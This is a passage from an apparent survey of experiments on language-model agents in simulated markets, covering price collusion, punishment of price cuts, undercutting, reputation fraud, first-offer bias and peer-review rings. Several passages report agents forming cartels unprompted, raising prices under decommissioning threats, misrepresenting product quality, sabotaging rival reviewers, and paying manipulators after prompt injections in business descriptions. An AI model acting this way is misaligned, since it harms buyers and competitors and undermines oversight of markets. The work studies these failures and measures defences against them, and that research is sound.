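Some firms may choose the second arrangement just to save money, since asking a model for a new price every period is expensive. The arrangement can also be profitable. When an agent of this kind competed against four trial-and-error programs in turn, it took 71–72% of the combined profits, mostly by undercutting them. So a firm can gain from switching to a language model even if the switch lowers prices. A regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss the choices that determine whether customers overpay.

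### Sellers that can talk

Sellers in these markets can communicate only through their prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studies sellers that can also exchange messages. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and they trade when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers valued it at $80. They traded for 30 rounds, and GPT-4.1 played every buyer and seller in the tests below.

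In most versions, each seller could send one message per round to all the others. Some sellers also received a message from a fictional chief executive, who threatened to decommission them if their profit margins weren't healthy. Others received a warning that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licences.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
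| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. A smaller model also scored their written reasoning as showing more intent to coordinate. But they earned less total profit on average than sellers that couldn't talk, which suggests that they lost trades by asking for high prices. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both prices and profits, so this is weak evidence that talking raises profits.

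Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between the two valuations, as the competitive price. However, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade, so an average of $90.52 doesn't show that sellers charged more than the competitive price. The chief executive's message had a much clearer effect, but collusion need not be the cause. A seller that expects to be decommissioned if its margins are low has good reason to ask for more, whatever the others do. Regulators should worry most that the warning about oversight made almost no difference once the sellers were under this pressure.

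Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, raise the broader objection that high prices are evidence of collusion only if agents that aren't colluding would reach the competitive price, and it isn't clear that language models would. They had 11 buyers and 11 sellers trade for five rounds in a double auction where the competitive outcome was six trades per round at $2.00. Their design followed Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments, in which human traders moved close to the competitive price within a few rounds.

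None of the three models they tested got as close. The last column below shows how far prices were from $2.00 in the final round, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Average price, final round | Share of possible gains achieved, final round | Typical distance from $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 67% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 72% | 28.1% |
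| Humans (Smith) | $2.03 | not reported | 3.5% |

GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited for the other side to concede, so many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. Agrawal and colleagues count one-cent reductions by sellers in a stalled market as a possible signal that the sellers are willing to cooperate. Struski and colleagues saw the same small steps from both buyers and sellers, and think they may reflect anchoring on other traders' offers. Some prices in their markets were also too low, which seller collusion can't explain. These doubts about collusion apply less to Fish and colleagues' duopoly, where implantation gives direct evidence that worries about a rival's response raise prices.

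#### Dividing the market and fixing prices

Sellers can also restrain competition through market division, in which rivals split up products, customers or regions and each acts as a monopolist in its own part. If two firms could both sell tea and coffee, one might sell only tea and the other only coffee. A regulator who looks for matching prices would miss this kind of collusion, because the two firms sell different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha, Cai and Chen (2024) study language-model agents in markets with several goods.

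Models have openly fixed prices in simulations by the company Andon Labs, in which they run vending businesses. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports that leading models in the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, formed de facto price cartels without being told to. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 Andon Labs experiment in which models used their ability to communicate to collude. These cases are closer to explicit collusion than anything in the standard market. They show that some models will cooperate against customers when they can communicate, but not how common this is.

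### Undercutting and bankruptcy

Karten and colleagues found the opposite problem in an experiment they call "The Crash". Five firms sell the same product for up to 365 days. Each firm starts with $500, buys stock at $1 a unit, and pays $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% on its cash. About 30 customers arrive each day. In the basic version, each customer compares three firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of money leaves the market for good. A firm that sold nothing would run out after about 51 days.

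Karten and colleagues ran this version three times with each model, for a total of 15 firms per model.

| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Bankrupt firms | Average final price, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 13 of 15 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 10 of 15 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0 of 15 | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the GPT-5.4 firms followed a similar pattern. Customers benefited only briefly, because the surviving firms then charged more than three times cost. The Claude firms settled on a price at which they could all survive. Three runs are too few to rank the models reliably, but the difference between 13 bankruptcies and none is hard to attribute to chance.

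More firms failed when customers could compare more prices. When each customer saw all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when Karten and colleagues had told all five firms never to sell below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. The same instruction worked better when customers compared three firms, and cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate to 7% once all five firms had it. But a cartel would also want every seller to ignore its rivals' discounts. In the stable markets, prices ranged from about 1.5 to 2.7 times cost, which could be a healthy margin or an excessive one depending on how much a firm needs to cover its overheads and taxes.

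Gemini 3 Flash kept prices near the monopoly level in Bichler and colleagues' experiment but drove them below cost in the Crash, so neither result shows a fixed tendency of the model. Customers in the Crash buy from the cheapest seller, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini also kept prices high when Bichler and colleagues tested such a market. The firms' shorter memory probably can't explain it either. They see only their last three days, but shortening the record didn't lower prices in Bichler and colleagues' standard market. The Crash also has more sellers, overheads, a tax on savings and stock that firms must buy before they know how much they will sell. Any of these might push a firm to cut its price for quick cash, and an experimenter could test this by removing them one at a time.

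## Experiments on whether high prices are enforced and what weakens them

Most of the experiments above measured prices and profits, which can't show whether sellers would punish a price cut. Calvano and colleagues found such punishment among Q-learning programs, but other researchers have explained similar prices without punishment. As Lee recounts, Abada and Lambin and, separately, den Boer and colleagues showed that programs can reach seemingly collusive prices because they explore too little. Asker and colleagues showed that prices depend heavily on whether a program also learns what it would have earned at the prices it didn't charge.

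Suppose a program in the standard two-seller market tries $1.50 early on, while its rival is charging $1.20. It earns only $11 per 100 customers, records a low profit for $1.50, and rarely tries that price again. Later, when both sellers charge the monopoly price of $1.93, a cut to $1.50 would earn it $38 instead of $34, but the program never learns this. If its rival has made the same mistake, both keep charging $1.93 even though neither would punish a cut. A program that calculated what $1.50 would have earned against each of its rival's prices would correct the error.

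Language models don't learn this way, but they may have fixed habits, such as charging twice their cost, or may misread the market.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment directly. Their audit works as follows.

1. They let two agents compete for a while, then copy the whole market, including each agent's history and notes and the random draws that will shape its next answers.
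2. In the copy, they replace one seller's price for a single period. If both sellers charge $1.81, for example, a 10% cut takes one of them to $1.63.
3. They run the original and the copy for several more periods and compare the rival's prices. A rival that charges $1.63 in the copy and still $1.81 in the original has matched the cut in full, which scores 1.
4. They compare this score with that of a seller who merely maximises current profit. Such a seller also lowers its price when its rival does, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.
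5. They add up what the cut earned or cost the cheat. If cutting still pays, nobody is enforcing the high price.

Three further checks guard against false conclusions. Some agents optimize only for the current period, so they have no reason to punish, and their responses provide a baseline without strategy. Other runs multiply all prices and costs by ten, which should leave sellers in the same relative position if they respond to the market's incentives, but not if they default to a particular number. Finally, Tran and Yu run the test on agents they have told to punish, to check that it detects the punishment.

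The comparison with a profit-maximising seller matters because earlier evidence of punishment was ambiguous. Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly because an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after telling it that only the current period counted.

### Which agents punish

Q-learning programs passed the test in the pricing market. They answered a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the cheat lost money.

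The same kind of program failed this test in a simulated financial market where two traders have private information about an asset's value. Each can earn more by placing larger orders, but large orders move the price against them both, so a cartel would place smaller ones. The Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from the competitive level of trading to the cartel level. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to place larger orders, the other didn't react, and the first gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Traders programmed to maximize only the current period's profit held back even more, although future punishment couldn't have deterred them. The cause was the exploration problem described above. Random price movements made some large orders look unprofitable, and the programs stopped placing them. The restraint disappeared when the programs also learned what the orders they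 hadn't placed would have earned.

Tran and Yu tested nine language models acting on instructions alone in the pricing market, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Six of the others ran under Tran and Yu's own instructions, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, making seven set-ups. Multiplying all money amounts by ten shifted the relative price level in six of the seven, so the models were partly responding to the numbers themselves. Qwen3-8B, for example, charged well above the monopoly price at the original scale and about the monopoly price at the new one. Qwen3-32B followed price cuts more closely than a profit-maximiser would, but it did so even when told to ignore the future.

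GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full, where a profit-maximiser would have matched about 37% of it. The measured cost of cheating was too noisy to show whether the model punished the cut, so that conclusion is based on the size of its response. Only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, prices were still falling in two sessions when they ended after 100 periods, and average profit wasn't clearly above the Nash level. Tran and Yu retested only the two cartel-like sessions, which they picked after seeing the results. The experiment shows that a language model can punish price cuts without being told to, but it is weak evidence of how often this keeps prices high.

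The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16%, but none of these models retaliated. This is compatible with Fish and colleagues' finding that planting a worry about price wars raises an agent's price. Two sellers can each avoid cutting prices for fear of a price war that neither would start, which keeps prices high without any enforcement.

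### The same profit with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different prices and training makes the profitable ones more likely. They varied the model's rival during training, then paired the trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind for Qwen3-0.6B, with the cheat's gain or loss converted to dollars for a market of 100 customers per period.

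| Rival in training | Price against its own copy | Profit, relative to Nash | Share of a 10% cut that the copy follows | Cheat's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0 | −$1.80 |
| One that copies its last price | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | +$8.70 |
| One that often cheats | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1 | −$4.00 |

The model trained against its own copy set its price 50 cents above cost, close to the Nash price, and cutting the price from there loses money whatever the rival does. The other two pairs cannot be told apart by their prices and profits alone, but in one of them either seller could gain $8.70 by cheating for a single period.

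The difference comes from the rival each model faced in training. One model trained against a rival that copied its last price and so never cut first. That model learned that its own cuts would reduce its later profit, but it had no chance to learn how to respond to a rival's cut. The other trained against a cheating rival that charged the monopoly price, cut it by 10–25% in about half of all periods, and then raised it again. Matching the cuts was immediately profitable, so the model learned to match them. It was never rewarded for keeping prices high, but if two firms bought this agent separately, each would face a copy that enforced a cartel price.

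This enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly, and in two others the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even in the pairs that enforced high prices, a seller could profit from a price cut of up to 5%, and only larger cuts reliably lost money.

The trained models also never learned the most effective response to the cheating rival, a steep price war that would have stopped it from cheating for ten periods. They tried it at most 23 times in about 40,000 answers per run, too rarely to learn that it was profitable. When Tran and Yu forced the price war into one answer in ten, the models learned it in every run, though most used it only in situations like those where it had been forced. Too little exploration can therefore keep models from learning to enforce high prices, and it can also produce high prices that only look enforced.

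Matching is easier to learn because the rival's last price appears in the prompt and the model only has to copy it. Nineteen trained versions of the model received one extra line in their prompts, an unexplained "reference price" of $1.34. Sixteen of them opened at exactly that price in at least 97% of their runs. A marketplace that shows a suggested price to every seller's agent might raise or lower all their prices at once.

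All the trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and Tran and Yu didn't audit frontier models from companies other than OpenAI. A test that uses price cuts lasting one period would also miss a seller that punishes only repeated cuts.

### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers bring prices down, but did not test for punishment. They based the experiments on their theoretical result that collusion needs every seller to be patient and able to see its rivals' behaviour.

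The main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in the standard market. It was not given the demand formula. The instructions set the discount factor at 0.95 for patient agents and at 0 for myopic agents, so that only current profit counted for the myopic ones. Each condition had ten runs, and each run ended when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

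| Two sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price of $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both myopic | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

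Patience had a clear effect here but not in Fish and colleagues' experiment, probably because a discount factor of zero is a much stronger instruction than a preference for earlier profit.

The mixed-patience result only partly fits the theory, which predicts that both sellers' prices should fall to the Nash price. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the myopic one about $1.60. By the market's demand formula, $1.60 is nearly the most profitable single-period response to $1.65, and it earns the myopic seller about 13% more than its rival. The remaining 15 cents above the Nash price therefore probably come from the patient seller keeping its price high, since the threat of future punishment gives a myopic seller no incentive to do so.

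In a typical run, a seller that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at $1.60. The better-informed seller tried raising its price, got no response, and then undercut its rival by five cents. Keppo and colleagues take this as support for the theory that sellers need to monitor each other. Tran and Yu's findings suggest it may also happen because a model that can't see its rival's price has no number to copy. Hiding prices might help buyers under either explanation, so its success wouldn't prove that the sellers had been enforcing high prices.

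The Q-learning percentages are less reliable than they look. The pairs' prices never settled, so the table uses the lower of the two prices in the last period, which understates the average price customers paid.

A repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, gave much higher prices. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, which is 57% above the Nash price. The markup fell to 36% ($2.00) with unequal patience and 42% ($2.09) with unequal data, which Keppo and colleagues count as confirmation. But even these lower prices are above the monopoly price. The two patient sellers priced so far above it that each would earn only about $24 per 100 customers. Sellers with unequal patience would earn about $33 each, so the change helped customers a little and sellers a good deal more.

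### How many sellers it takes

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers, and report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured each increase against $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join, so the table also compares each price with the correct Nash price for that number of sellers, recalculated from the demand formula.

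| Patient sellers | Average price | Above $1.47, as reported | Nash price for that number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Four sellers therefore kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did. The five-seller figure is again the lowest price at the end of runs that never settled, so the true average was higher. Prices did fall sharply when the number of sellers rose from three to four, and agreement took 542 periods on average instead of 208. But the experiment is weaker evidence that a fourth or fifth competitor breaks up collusion than it appears from the reported percentages.

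The three-seller result is also odd because theory predicts that collusion gets harder as sellers join, yet three sellers charged more than two. Their price of $2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, which would suggest very capable collusion. But it is also exactly twice their cost, the same round number that Tran and Yu's small models settled on. Repeating the runs in a different currency would help show whether the sellers found the monopoly price or just settled on a round number.

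### Sellers from different companies

In every earlier experiment with more than two sellers, all the sellers ran on the same model. Lee filled a four-seller market with the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All were set to minimum reasoning. Of the 11 combinations tested, four used one model for every seller, six used two models with two sellers each, and one used all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The Nash price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

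| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
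| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The collusion index is misleading for the GPT market. Its negative value would normally suggest fierce competition, but the sellers earned little because prices in most runs drifted far above the monopoly price and customers stopped buying. GPT also destabilized the markets it shared with other models. Only 6 of 60 runs settled across the three compositions that pair GPT with each of the other models, which the table omits.

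Mixing models made no clear difference on average. The outcome depended on which models were present, which Lee traces to their opening prices. Every Gemini seller started at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models nearly stopped adjusting and the market froze where it was. Markets with Gemini started higher and, unless GPT was also present, tended to freeze higher. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at the opening price of $3.00, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium although each was earning less than half the Nash profit.

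These comparisons need some caution because, in Lee's main test, none of the seven differences between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts remains statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the market with one seller of each model. Its difference is significant in a second test after the same correction, and the drop in collusion was almost identical in two batches of runs on different days.

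#### The leader earns less

When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged $1.79. That six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a noticeably larger profit. Gemini also earned less than Claude in the markets they shared. So Gemini, which raised the market price, gained the least from it of the three models that colluded. GPT earned less than every model it shared a market with, but apparently because its constant small adjustments were badly timed.

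Lee compares this with price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and others follow with slightly lower prices, taking more of the sales. The arrangement lasts only if the leader tolerates being undercut. Gemini did, responding to only about one in five new undercuts once the market had settled, and Claude responded to slightly fewer. By the audit's standard, these results look more like frozen prices than an enforced cartel, though Lee observed undercuts that occurred on their own and didn't force any.

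Keppo and colleagues also describe a leader in their market with a larger and a smaller model, but this leader did better. The larger model held its price steady while the smaller one experimented. Once the smaller model had settled at around $1.80, the larger one moved to about $1.75, which would earn it about 15% more than its follower. Evidently, a leader loses money by charging the highest price, not by being the first to hold its price steady.

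### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies found different levels of collusion among four sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices ended 42% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. In Lee's, they ended 80% of the way with four Claude sellers and 24% with four DeepSeek sellers. The choice of model could explain the whole gap between the studies, since the gap between Lee's two models was larger. But Keppo and colleagues also used a reasoning model, told it how much to value the future and showed it up to 100 past periods, while Lee switched reasoning off or nearly off and showed 20. Lee ran no markets with two or three sellers, so Lee's results can't show whether a fourth seller made collusion harder.

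Keppo and colleagues recommend encouraging firms to use different algorithms, while Lee finds that different models can collude as well as identical ones. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because both studies found high prices when sellers ran on different language models with the same goal and information. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices fell when sellers differed in their goals, data or type of program. A regulator who only required firms to buy from different vendors could end up with a pairing like Gemini and Claude, the most collusive of Lee's 11 markets.

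Keppo and colleagues' case for diversity also relies on pairs whose prices never settled. Unsettled prices can still be very high, as they were in Lee's GPT markets.

### Choosing a remedy

Buyers pay the same $2.00 whether or not the sellers enforce it, but a firm in an unenforced market gives up profit by keeping its price there. In Tran and Yu's unenforced market, a 10% price cut would have earned a seller an extra $8.70 in a period, beyond its profit of about $33. This gives the seller's owner a strong reason to replace or retrain the agent, so better testing by firms could lower prices without a regulator. In the enforced market, the same test would give the owner no reason to change the price.

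Competition may also only partly correct a shared habit of pricing high. Lee's DeepSeek sellers undercut Gemini by a few cents and then mostly stopped, so the average price remained $1.82. An entrant that prices just below the leader takes some of its sales but saves customers little.

Another option is to change the agents' instructions. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and the price charged by two patient sellers fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. The instruction worked without anyone knowing what had kept prices high. But at that price, each seller would earn only about $2 per 100 customers, a tenth of the Nash profit. Few firms would therefore adopt such an instruction voluntarily, and a regulator would struggle to check whether they had.

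To find out which kind of market it faces, a regulator would have to see how sellers respond to a price cut. Nobody can copy a live market, so Tran and Yu suggest testing agents in a simulated replica or comparing deliberate price cuts across similar markets. It may also help to pair an agent with copies of itself and try cuts of several sizes, because the enforcement Tran and Yu found depended on both the pairing and the size of the cut.

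## Experiments on reputation, false identities and voting among language-model agents

In the pricing experiments, customers always got the product they paid for, and every seller had one name. Sellers in real markets can misdescribe their goods or trade under several names, and buyers rely on ratings to catch them.

### The Lemon Market

Karten and colleagues built a simulated used-car market, the "Lemon Market", to test whether language-model buyers can protect themselves from a seller with many names. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers trade for 50 rounds. Each car is in poor, fair, good or mint condition. Only the seller knows the condition, and it writes the car's description. In each round, a buyer sees up to five randomly chosen listings, each with its price, description and seller's score, and can buy at most one car. The buyer then votes the seller up or down based on how well the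 description matched the car. A seller's score is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes.

In some markets, one deceiver secretly runs three, six or nine of the twelve sellers. All its cars are poor, but it advertises them as better and varies its writing style so the listings don't look alike. When an identity's score falls below 0.3, the deceiver drops it and starts a new one at 0.8. This whitewashing is easy because a new identity is free and starts with a good score. Karten and colleagues scripted the strategy, so the experiment tests how well buyers defend themselves, not whether a seller would choose to cheat.

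Gemini 3 Flash played all the sellers, and three models took turns as the buyers. Each combination had three runs.

| False identities | Share of all sellers | Deceiver's share of revenue | Bids per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 25% | under 5% | about 10 |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 10–17% | about 6 |

When there were nine false identities, Claude and GPT buyers let through more fraud than Gemini buyers did, but three runs are too few to rank the models reliably.

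The reputation scores distinguished honest sellers, who kept nearly perfect scores, from the false identities, whose scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues report that buyers didn't use this gap systematically. A buyer that refused every seller with a score below 0.7 would probably have avoided most of the fraud, though not fraud by identities that had just restarted at 0.8. Still, the buyers did much better than chance. If they had picked cars at random and all cars had sold at similar prices, nine false identities would have taken about 75% of the revenue.

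Even a small share of fraud is expensive for buyers. In the simulation, a mint car is worth $50,000 and a poor one $5,000. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a car sold as mint gains $5,000 if it is mint and loses $40,000 if it is poor, so one fraud wipes out the gains from eight good purchases. If every car sold for $45,000 as mint, buyers as a group would lose money once fraud exceeded 11% of revenue.

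Karten and colleagues attribute the fall in bids to buyers passing on suspicious listings. But the market always had twelve sellers, so raising the number of false identities from three to nine also cut the number of honest sellers from nine to three. Bids might have fallen even if buyers had trusted the remaining honest sellers as much as before.

#### Sceptical buyers and trained buyers

Karten and colleagues then gave buyers a more sceptical prompt. They listed the usual price range for each condition, warned that some sellers misdescribe their cars, and told buyers to weigh the description, the seller's score and their own past purchases. Buyers also reviewed their earlier decisions. With six false identities and Gemini buyers, these changes cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% without much effect on trade. The buyers' combined result improved from a heavy loss to nearly breaking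 even.

Training had a smaller measured effect. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, rewarding it for spotting false sellers, making good purchases and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, even as the number of false identities grew from three to about seven. However, the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training, so the gain could be partly chance. A buyer can also get a high detection rate by distrusting everyone. The trained model's rate of honest purchases varied between 17% and 33%, which the researchers describe as cautious. The sellers it trained against ran on a fixed model, so they couldn't adapt to it.

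### Sellers that decide to cheat

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers, and sellers decide whether to cheat. In each round, a seller chooses whether to produce high or low quality and which to advertise. The advertised quality determines the price, and the true quality determines the production cost. For example, if a product advertised as high quality sells for $10, and making it costs $6 at high quality and $2 at low quality, an honest seller earns $4 per sale and a dishonest one earns $8.

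Buyers learn a product's true quality only after paying, and then rate the seller with a thumbs up or down. When ratings were the only check on sellers, they misrepresented their products without being told to. Adding a deposit that a seller forfeits for a false claim reduced the deception. Lei and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, with language-model sellers and human buyers, found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on using easily fooled language models as buyers.

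The market in the experiment can also delay ratings by several rounds, so buyers start with no information. All of these results come from GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models may be more honest or better at hiding dishonesty.

### The first offer wins

Buyers can also make mistakes when nobody has faked anything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language-model agents. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has outdoor seating. The agent searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The purchase counts as a success only if it meets all of the customer's requirements.

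The agents strongly favoured whichever business answered first. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first of three offers 60–100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%), when GPT-4.1 hired building contractors. Some agents paid as soon as the first offer arrived, without comparing it with others.

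Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a better one arrives later, and another of the tests suggests that this happens. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers ended up worse off, by only 4.3% with GPT-4o but by 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them.

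This bias rewards businesses for speed. A restaurant that offers a meal for $12 within a second could beat one that takes five seconds to offer it for $10, so both would gain more from faster software than from better food. A marketplace could hold the offers and show them together, but this would help only if agents then compared them properly. In the test of search results, the stronger models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures marketing cues by the price premium they can offset, found that AI shoppers strongly favoured the first option.

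Nobody appears to have repeated the Magentic experiment directly with 2026 models, so its figures are best read as a description of models from 2024 and 2025. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, guards against the problem by requiring each agent to show first that the order of the options doesn't determine its choice. Otherwise, the agent's choices couldn't be used to infer its preferences.

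#### False claims in the shop window

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of these businesses claimed awards they hadn't won or invented satisfied customers, and others spread alarm about competitors. The most direct attacks were prompt injections, passages written to look like instructions to the customer's agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulator, and ordinary sales tactics such as false claims of popularity also worked on them.

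The market had no ratings and no repeat customers, so an agent couldn't check a claim about 50,000 happy diners against any record. A reputation system would provide a record, but businesses could fake that too.

### Agents that score their rivals

A rating is less trustworthy when the rater competes with the party it rates. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict in simulated academic conferences, where every agent both submits papers and reviews other agents' papers. Translation agents that rate one another in a registry would face much the same conflict. A reviewer can sabotage a rival by scoring it two levels below the honest score, or collude with an ally by giving it the top score. Auditors check 1% of dishonest reviews and ban the reviewer from submitting for two rounds.

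Li and colleagues ran 90 conferences, each with 50 language-model agents and ten rounds. Most conferences that allowed collusion had two rings of five agents. In some conferences, every agent could submit the same number of papers. In others, agents with higher past scores could submit more, so a bad review also reduced a rival's future opportunities. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival when they had the chance. For the last two rows, Li and colleagues told ring members to care only about their own papers, not the ring's.

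| Model and rule | Ring members, against outsiders | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, equal limits | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, limits based on past scores | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, equal limits | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, limits based on past scores | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, own papers only | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, own papers only | 26% | 15% |

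Ring members have a rational motive for some of this sabotage. When it pushes a rival's paper out, another rejected paper takes the place. If 20 papers could take it, a reviewer with one of them has a 5% chance of benefiting, while a ring of five with one paper each has a 25% chance at the same risk of an audit. But members still sabotaged more than other reviewers when they counted only their own papers, which removes this motive. In the same situation, a program that maximised its own acceptances showed no such effect (14% for members and 17% for others). Li and colleagues link the remaining difference to earlier findings that language models favour their own group.

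The prompts explicitly offered sabotage as an option, so the rates don't measure how often agents would think of it unprompted. The comparison between ring members and other agents is more informative because both had the same option. Ring membership increased sabotage in both models, even though Qwen fabricated more than half of the papers it wrote and DeepSeek fewer than 1%.

#### Who picks the reviewers

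Li and colleagues also simulated much larger conferences with programmed agents instead of language models. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, while sabotage changed only 0.7%. But sabotage weakened the correlation between scores and true quality by 0.20, while collusion left it almost unchanged. An operator who checks only whether scores track quality on average could therefore miss colluding reviewers who are displacing better papers.

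How much a ring can gain depends mainly on who assigns the reviewers. Suppose a conference has 10,000 reviewers, a ring has 20 members and each paper gets four reviewers.

1. If the conference assigns reviewers at random, a member's paper can expect 4 × 19/9,999 allies among its reviewers, or about 0.008. Fewer than one paper in a hundred meets an ally.
2. If the allies can ask to review the paper and the conference grants each request with a probability of 10%, the chance that none of the 19 succeeds is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The paper therefore meets an ally at least 86% of the time.
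3. The second calculation doesn't contain the number of reviewers, so a larger conference is no safer.

In the simulations, collusion got 0.243% of the ring's papers accepted under random assignment, 42.7% when the conference granted 10% of requests, and 71.0% when it granted 30%. The conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of requests to keep the chance of meeting an ally below 10%. An open registry where any client can rate any agent in effect grants every request, so the registry's growth alone won't protect its scores from collusion.

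Small collusion rings may do limited damage overall. *CABAL* (2026) simulated a conference with 92 agents who both wrote and reviewed papers, and had none, 20% or 50% of them collude in rings of two or three to get assigned each other's papers. Li and colleagues describe the effects on the whole venue as modest, though collusion still harms authors whose papers lose their places.

### Attackers, money and time

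The deceiver in the Lemon Market followed a poor fixed rule. It kept identities with scores of 0.4 or 0.5, which stood out next to the honest sellers' near-perfect scores. A human fraudster would soon notice that these identities sell badly and might retire them at 0.7 instead, so that buyers saw them only with scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Buyers that had learned to distrust low scores would then have much less information to judge by. None of these experiments included a person who studied the buyers and changed tactics.

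Using real data doesn't by itself solve this problem. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from 66 million actual payments by agents, worth $6.1 million, but tests the ratings against simulated attackers.

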